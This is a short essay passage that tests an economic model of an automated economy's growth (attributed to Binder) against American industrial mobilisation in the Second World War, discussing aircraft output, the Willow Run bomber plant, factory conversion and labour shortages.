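American mobilisation in the Second World War is a useful check on these models, because the government wanted fast growth and could pay for it. The United States made about 6,000 aircraft in 1939 and 86,000 in 1943, so production doubled roughly every year. But the whole economy grew by only about three-quarters between 1940 and 1944, and electricity generation by roughly 60%. Similarly, in Binder's model, small industries expand quickly by drawing on the rest of the economy, while the energy supply takes years to double.

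Converting existing factories helped during the war, but Binder finds that it would save an automated economy a few months at most. Much of today's capital consists of homes, shops and hospitals, which are little use for making machinery, and people still need most of what the rest produces. The United States also began its mobilisation with idle factories and about one worker in seven unemployed, so at first it could increase production without building much.

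New factories took longer. Ford began building a huge bomber factory at Willow Run, Michigan, in spring 1941. The factory completed its first bomber in autumn 1942 and did not reach its full rate of about one an hour until 1944. Part of that delay came from training tens of thousands of workers, which robots could avoid by copying one another's skills. The rest came from constructing the building, making specialised tools and correcting the design, so Binder's six-month average delay may be too short for such a factory.

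By 1944 only about 1% of American workers were unemployed, and there were few people left to hire. This fits Binder's view that a shortage of workers normally stops an industrial boom. We can't tell from the war how long the boom would have lasted if the factories had been able to make workers too.
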